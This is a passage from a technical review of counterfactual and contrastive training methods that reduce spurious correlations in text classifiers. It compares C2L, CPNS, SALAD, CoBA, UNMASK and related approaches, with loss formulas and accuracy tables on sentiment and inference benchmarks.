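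$$\mathcal{L}_c=\max\big(0,\;1+s(x,x^+)-s(x,x^-)\big)\qquad \mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_c$$

Here $s$ is the distance between two embeddings, so a smaller $s$ means they are more alike. If the positive is 0.4 from the original and the negative is 0.9 from it, the margin loss is 0.5. The loss is zero when the negative is at least 1 further away than the positive. The best weight $\lambda$ was 0.1 on SST-2, 0.7 on the longer film reviews from IMDb and 1.0 on a dataset of food reviews. Larger weights worked better where C2L found fewer causal words.

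Masking words in both the positive and the negative prevents the encoder from distinguishing them by the presence of a mask token. The masked negative also has no label, so a badly chosen word never produces a mislabelled training example, as a failed antonym swap can.

However, the pairs do more to strengthen "wonderful" than to weaken "Spielberg". The negative still contains the director's name, so the name doesn't help to separate it from the original. Only a positive that masks the name trains the encoder to ignore it. If C2L picks the word to mask at random, that happens one time in four in this five-word review, but only about one time in 200 in a 200-word review. If the search wrongly identifies "Spielberg" as the causal word, training pushes the review away from its copy without the name, and the embedding represents the director more strongly than before.

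### Results on revised texts

Choi and colleagues trained on about 1,700 original IMDb reviews, or a similar number of inference pairs, and tested on the versions that crowdworkers had revised to change the label. The table gives the mean percentage accuracy over three runs and the spread between runs.

| Training | Original reviews | Revised reviews | Revised inference pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 90.6 ± 2.1 | 89.3 ± 2.0 | 52.7 ± 2.3 |
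| Pairs drawn from texts with the same or different labels | 91.3 ± 0.4 | 90.4 ± 0.5 | 52.2 ± 0.7 |
| Top-gradient word masked, no test | 90.9 ± 1.2 | 91.9 ± 0.2 | 53.2 ± 1.9 |
| Word tested with one altered sentence | 89.0 ± 0.3 | 90.9 ± 0.7 | 53.0 ± 1.8 |
| C2L | 91.3 ± 1.4 | 92.6 ± 1.3 | 54.5 ± 2.1 |

C2L beat BERT by 3.3 points on the revised reviews, but masking the word with the largest gradient, without any test, gained 2.6 points. The remaining 0.7 points correspond to about three of the 488 test reviews, and C2L's results varied by more than that from run to run. On natural language inference, C2L's gain of 1.8 points is smaller than the run-to-run spread of either model, and its accuracy on the original pairs was 76.2%, compared with 77.4% for BERT. These results support contrastive training with masked words, at least for reviews, but they are little evidence that the four-substitute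 test adds anything.

Transfer to other kinds of text is a better test. In each row below, the researchers trained the model on the first dataset and tested it on the second without further training.

| Training data → test data | BERT | Top-gradient word masked, no test | C2L |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDb → food reviews | 87.9 ± 2.2 | 88.7 ± 0.3 | 89.2 ± 0.5 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 86.9 ± 0.2 | 87.5 ± 0.7 | 87.6 ± 0.5 |
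| Food reviews → IMDb | 82.8 ± 1.8 | 82.3 ± 1.8 | 84.8 ± 0.9 |
| Food reviews → SST-2 | 74.4 ± 1.5 | 72.9 ± 1.6 | 77.5 ± 0.2 |
| SST-2 → IMDb | 88.1 ± 0.8 | 88.6 ± 0.6 | 89.6 ± 0.4 |
| SST-2 → food reviews | 81.3 ± 3.2 | 80.7 ± 0.9 | 84.3 ± 1.3 |
| Inference, phone calls → letters | 80.8 ± 0.7 | 80.6 ± 0.7 | 82.0 ± 0.7 |
| Inference, phone calls → face-to-face talk | 79.4 ± 0.1 | 79.3 ± 1.5 | 80.2 ± 0.6 |

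C2L gained an average of 1.7 points over BERT, while masking without a test gained nothing on average. This is what we would expect if the test removes words that predict the label in only one dataset. Each gain is small, but C2L beat BERT in all eight rows.

Two smaller results also support this. When Choi and colleagues trained on a quarter or half of the IMDb reviews and tested on the official IMDb test set, C2L did best, but with three quarters of the reviews, masking words without testing them first did better. They suggest that this simpler method also uses spurious features, which helps on reviews from the same source. They also give a few example sentences. In one about celebrity cameos that do not equal laughs, the gradient selected "celebrity" and C2L selected "not". In another, the gradient selected "taboo" and C2L selected "funny".

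### Sentences with several causal words

C2L tests one word at a time, so it can miss causal words when two words in a sentence express the same sentiment. If a review calls a film "excellent and marvelous", replacing "excellent" leaves "marvelous" in place. All four sentences may stay positive, so C2L would reject "excellent", and then "marvelous" for the same reason.

In *Automatic Counterfactual Augmentation for Robust Text Classification Based on Word-Group Search*, Song, Giunchiglia and colleagues (2023) look for groups of words instead. They take the words to which the classifier is most sensitive and replace groups of up to three with their antonyms, or with a mask token where a word has no antonym. The three groups that change the classifier's output most each give one negative, and they learn the weight of each negative during training. To make the positive, they mask about half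 of the sensitive words outside these groups, so it is more likely than C2L's positive to hide a word like "Spielberg".

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations via Counterfactual Contrastive Learning* (2025), by Cheng, Zhou and colleagues, introduces a method named CPNS. Its lead author is not the Cheng of FairFil. The team measured how much a word's effect depends on the rest of the text. In reviews of Kindle books, adding a positive word raised the probability of a positive label by 0.547 on average when the rest of the review had equal numbers of positive and negative words, but by only 0.239 when the rest had three more positive words than negative ones. A method that accepts only words whose effect exceeds a fixed threshold would therefore discard genuine sentiment words in enthusiastic reviews.

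CPNS scores words by the probabilities of necessity and sufficiency, the two properties that Joshi and colleagues used to distinguish a director's name from negation. For a positive word, these are the chance that a positive review containing it would not have been positive without it, and the chance that adding it to a negative review would make it positive. Neither is directly observable, because each review exists in only one version. CPNS gets around this by assuming that a word pushes the sentiment in one direction wherever it appears. Let $p_1$ be the probability that a review is positive with the word and $p_0$ the probability without it. Under the assumption, a positive word changes the label of a share $p_1-p_0$ of reviews, and the two scores are

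$$\mathrm{PN}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}\qquad \mathrm{PS}=\frac{p_1-p_0}{1-p_0}$$

For "excellent" in a review that also says "marvelous", $p_1$ might be 0.98 and $p_0$ 0.90, so the necessity is about 0.08. This is about the same as the plain effect, so necessity is diluted in the same way. Sufficiency is diluted less because CPNS averages it over negative reviews, which contain fewer other positive words. If adding "excellent" to a negative review raises the probability from 0.05 to 0.35, the sufficiency is 0.30/0.95, or about 0.32.

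CPNS works as follows:

1. Take the words that an initial classifier associates most strongly with each label.
2. Estimate the sign of each word's effect, then its necessity and sufficiency.
3. Rank the words by the sum of the two scores and treat the top 20% as causal and the rest as spurious.
4. Mask the spurious words to make a positive and the causal words to make a negative.

In the sentence "The salads at Carl are so disgusting", the positive masks "Carl" and the negative masks "disgusting". This corrects the weakness in C2L's positives, because every positive now hides the words that the encoder should ignore. Minimising the contrastive loss as Cheng, Zhou and colleagues print it would pull the negative closer instead of pushing it away, and the formula of Song and colleagues has the same fault. Both use cosine similarities where C2L has distances, which is probably a misprint.

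With BERT, CPNS raised average accuracy from 80.7% to 83.1% on the six transfers between IMDb, food reviews and SST-2. The best competing method, a neural network that estimates average effects, reached 82.2%. The comparison did not include C2L, which gained an average of 1.9 points on the same transfers in its own study, against 2.4 for CPNS. These gains are hard to compare because the BERT baselines in the two studies differ by up to 6 points. Cheng, Zhou and colleagues had a language model label which words were causal, checked the labels by hand, and found that CPNS identified these words better than the other methods on all three datasets.

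The stated limitation is negation, which breaks the assumption that a word always affects the label in the same direction. "Good" usually makes a review more positive, but "not good" makes it more negative.

### SALAD and the re-tests of C2L

Masking the causal word removes the verdict without replacing it. *SALAD* (Bae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the language model GPT-4o-mini to write a negative with the opposite label. The prompt lists the important words and tells the model to change only a few of them. *SALAD* also adds the rewritten text to the ordinary training data with its new label, so "Spielberg" stops predicting the label, as happens with human revisions.

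To find out which parts of speech matter, Bae and colleagues delete all the verbs from the texts, then all the nouns, and so on, and record how much a trained classifier's accuracy drops each time. SALAD then creates positives by blanking out words from the parts of speech that hardly matter, such as articles and pronouns, with a new random choice in every pass through the data. For film reviews, nouns count as important, so SALAD never blanks out a director's name, and any reduction in the name's influence must come from the rewritten negatives.

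The study compares SALAD with C2L and other methods on RoBERTa-large. In the table, "random edits" means randomly swapping, inserting, deleting and replacing words, and the averages include datasets from other sources.

| Test | RoBERTa-large | C2L | Random edits | Human revisions | SALAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, revised reviews | 92.28 | 93.03 | 93.72 | 95.47 | 95.90 |
| Sentiment, average of six tests | 88.16 | 87.10 | 91.49 | 90.73 | 93.05 |
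| Sexism, revised sentences | 49.23 | 37.69 | 37.69 | 91.80 | 88.47 |
| Inference, revised pairs | 69.90 | 68.49 | 67.58 | 71.60 | 80.91 |
| Inference, average of four tests | 76.16 | 75.34 | 74.06 | 75.76 | 79.57 |

C2L did better than plain training on the revised reviews but slightly worse on average, and random edits did better than C2L on sentiment. On transfer between review datasets, C2L averaged 89.72% and plain training 89.62%, so the advantage that Choi and colleagues had found with BERT nearly disappeared.

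The weakness of masking is clearest in the sexism tests, which used sexist sentences that people had rewritten to be no longer sexist. C2L's accuracy was 37.69%, which is below chance, while the two methods that trained on rewritten sentences scored around 90%. A masked sentence can teach the classifier that a word matters, but it gives no example of similar wording with the other label.

Song and colleagues had found C2L more effective two years earlier. They trained a model on each of twelve datasets of reviews and abusive language, and tested it on four datasets, including the one it was trained on. C2L raised the average from 80.6% to 82.3% with BERT and from 81.7% to 84.7% with RoBERTa. Their own method reached 83.9% with BERT. The choice of RoBERTa therefore does not explain C2L's poor results in the SALAD study. Model size, the amount of training data and the tuning of $\lambda$ could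 all contribute, and neither study reports how much its results varied between runs.

In SALAD's ablation, training on the rewritten texts as ordinary data, with no contrastive loss, gave 89.59% on unfamiliar sentiment datasets. Adding the contrastive loss with randomly edited positives gave 91.45%, and using SALAD's own positives gave 92.15%. Adding contrastive training therefore mattered more than the choice of positives. *PairCFR* (2024) suggests that a contrastive loss helps because it aligns the texts' features as a whole, which counteracts the neglect of unedited features that Fan and colleagues call myopia.

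### Choosing edits from what a model relies on

C2L, CPNS and the method of Song and colleagues each take their candidate words from a single trained classifier, but classifiers disagree about which words matter. In *CoBA*, Jin, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared the five most important words for each of four models. On IMDb reviews, all four models shared an important word in fewer than 10% of cases, although at least two shared one in most cases.

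CoBA therefore takes a vote among several classifiers. A word counts as decisive if it affects the predictions of most of them, and as spurious if it affects only a few. A language model then changes the label by rewriting the parts of the text that contain decisive words, leaving the spurious words alone. Voting reduces errors peculiar to one model, just as C2L's four substitutes reduce errors peculiar to one sentence, but it helps less against bias in the data. If most reviews that mention Spielberg are positive, every classifier trained on them may learn to use the name, and the vote would then count it as decisive.

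On the revised IMDb reviews, CoBA raised BERT's accuracy from 52.3% to 87.2%. But plain BERT scored 89.3% on revised IMDb reviews in C2L's study, which is hard to reconcile with CoBA's 52.3% baseline, so the size of the improvement is little help in judging which method is better.

*Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) instead starts from dataset statistics. It finds the two-word phrases most strongly tied to a label and has a language model rewrite premises so that each phrase also appears with a different label. Other language models check the results. The method never tests whether a classifier uses the phrases, so some of the rewriting may fix correlations that do no harm.

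Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, add that test. Their example is the word "never", which goes with contradictions in the inference dataset MNLI, but which a model that trained on MNLI may or may not use. UNMASK works in four stages:

1. A language model reads training examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a short piece of code that returns true or false for a text.
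2. Statistical tests keep the patterns that predict a label in two separate parts of the data.
3. For each remaining pattern, a language model edits texts to remove the pattern and keep the meaning. The code confirms the removal, and a second language model checks the meaning.
4. If the edit significantly lowers the classifier's probability for the associated label, UNMASK concludes that the classifier relies on the pattern.

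BERT relied on nine of the ten patterns tested, and RoBERTa on six. RoBERTa ignored patterns linked to contradiction that BERT used, a difference that dataset statistics alone could not reveal. Ravuru and Srivastava then retrained only the final classification layer, on data in which each confirmed pattern appeared equally often with every label. This raised accuracy by up to 12.58 points on HANS, a test in which shared words suggest the wrong answer. UNMASK uses the edited texts only for testing, not as positives or negatives.

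UNMASK found no pattern that sentiment classifiers relied on in SST-2 or IMDb, and debiasing against the unconfirmed patterns did not help. C2L's largest experiments use the same two datasets, so its modest gains there might partly reflect a shortage of strong shortcuts. This evidence is limited because UNMASK keeps only patterns that occur often enough for a statistical test, so it may miss rare shortcuts such as a single director's name.

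A known shortcut can also be measured and removed without any training. In *Counterfactual Test-Time Augmentation for Shortcut Removal in Language Models*, Matton, Picard and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite each input with every value of the shortcut, such as a male and a female version of a biography, and average the classifier's predictions. If the female version gets a 0.8 probability of being a nurse's biography and the male version 0.5, the answer is 0.65 whichever version the person submitted. The difference in log-odds between the versions, here about 1.39, measures how strongly the model relies on gender. They average this difference over a batch of unlabelled texts to choose how to weight the predictions, and use equal weights if the shortcut is weak. In many cases, their method came close to models fine-tuned on balanced data. It doesn't use the counterfactuals as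 positives or negatives for contrastive learning, and the embeddings still contain gender.

### Selecting internal features

A classifier may respond to a tone or topic that no single word expresses, so words and phrases are only a rough guide to what it uses. Zhou and Zhu (2024), in *Fighting Spurious Correlations in Text Classification via a Causal Learning Perspective*, apply necessity and sufficiency to the numbers in the classifier's last layer. They first train the layer so that its numbers vary as independently as possible. To make a counterfactual, they set one number in the vector to zero and leave the text unchanged. They retrain only the last layer, with a penalty that favours numbers whose removal changes the prediction.

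A number in the text representation can be necessary for the classifier's prediction and still be spurious. If the classifier depends on "Spielberg", removing the number that represents directors will change its output. Zhou and Zhu counter this by giving more weight to the training texts that the first classifier got wrong, where a spurious feature has often misled it. Their formula for the lower bound on the combined probability of necessity and sufficiency also appears to contain a slip. It subtracts the probability that the label changes when the number is missing, which would favour useless numbers. The standard bound subtracts the probability that the label stays the same.

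Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Less is Enough*, use a language model's internal features to decide which new texts to write. They train a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses the model's activations as a long list of features, only a few of which are active for any text. A feature often corresponds to a recognisable concept. They then list the task-relevant features that are active in a large reference collection but not in the training data. For each missing feature, a language model writes several texts. The researchers show it two of these as examples, one that activates the feature strongly and one that activates it weakly, and have it write more. They keep the new texts that activate the feature. A model trained on 2,000 such texts followed instructions about as well as one trained on 300,000 texts from an earlier method.

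*Qwen-Scope* (2026) applies the same idea to safety training: it looks for safety-related features missing from the data and writes examples of them. Both methods add concepts that the training data lack, whereas debiasing has to find a concept that the model uses but should not. Li and colleagues use their contrasting texts only as examples in a prompt, but the texts could in principle become contrastive pairs, with a text that activates an unwanted feature as the original and a copy that does not as its positive.
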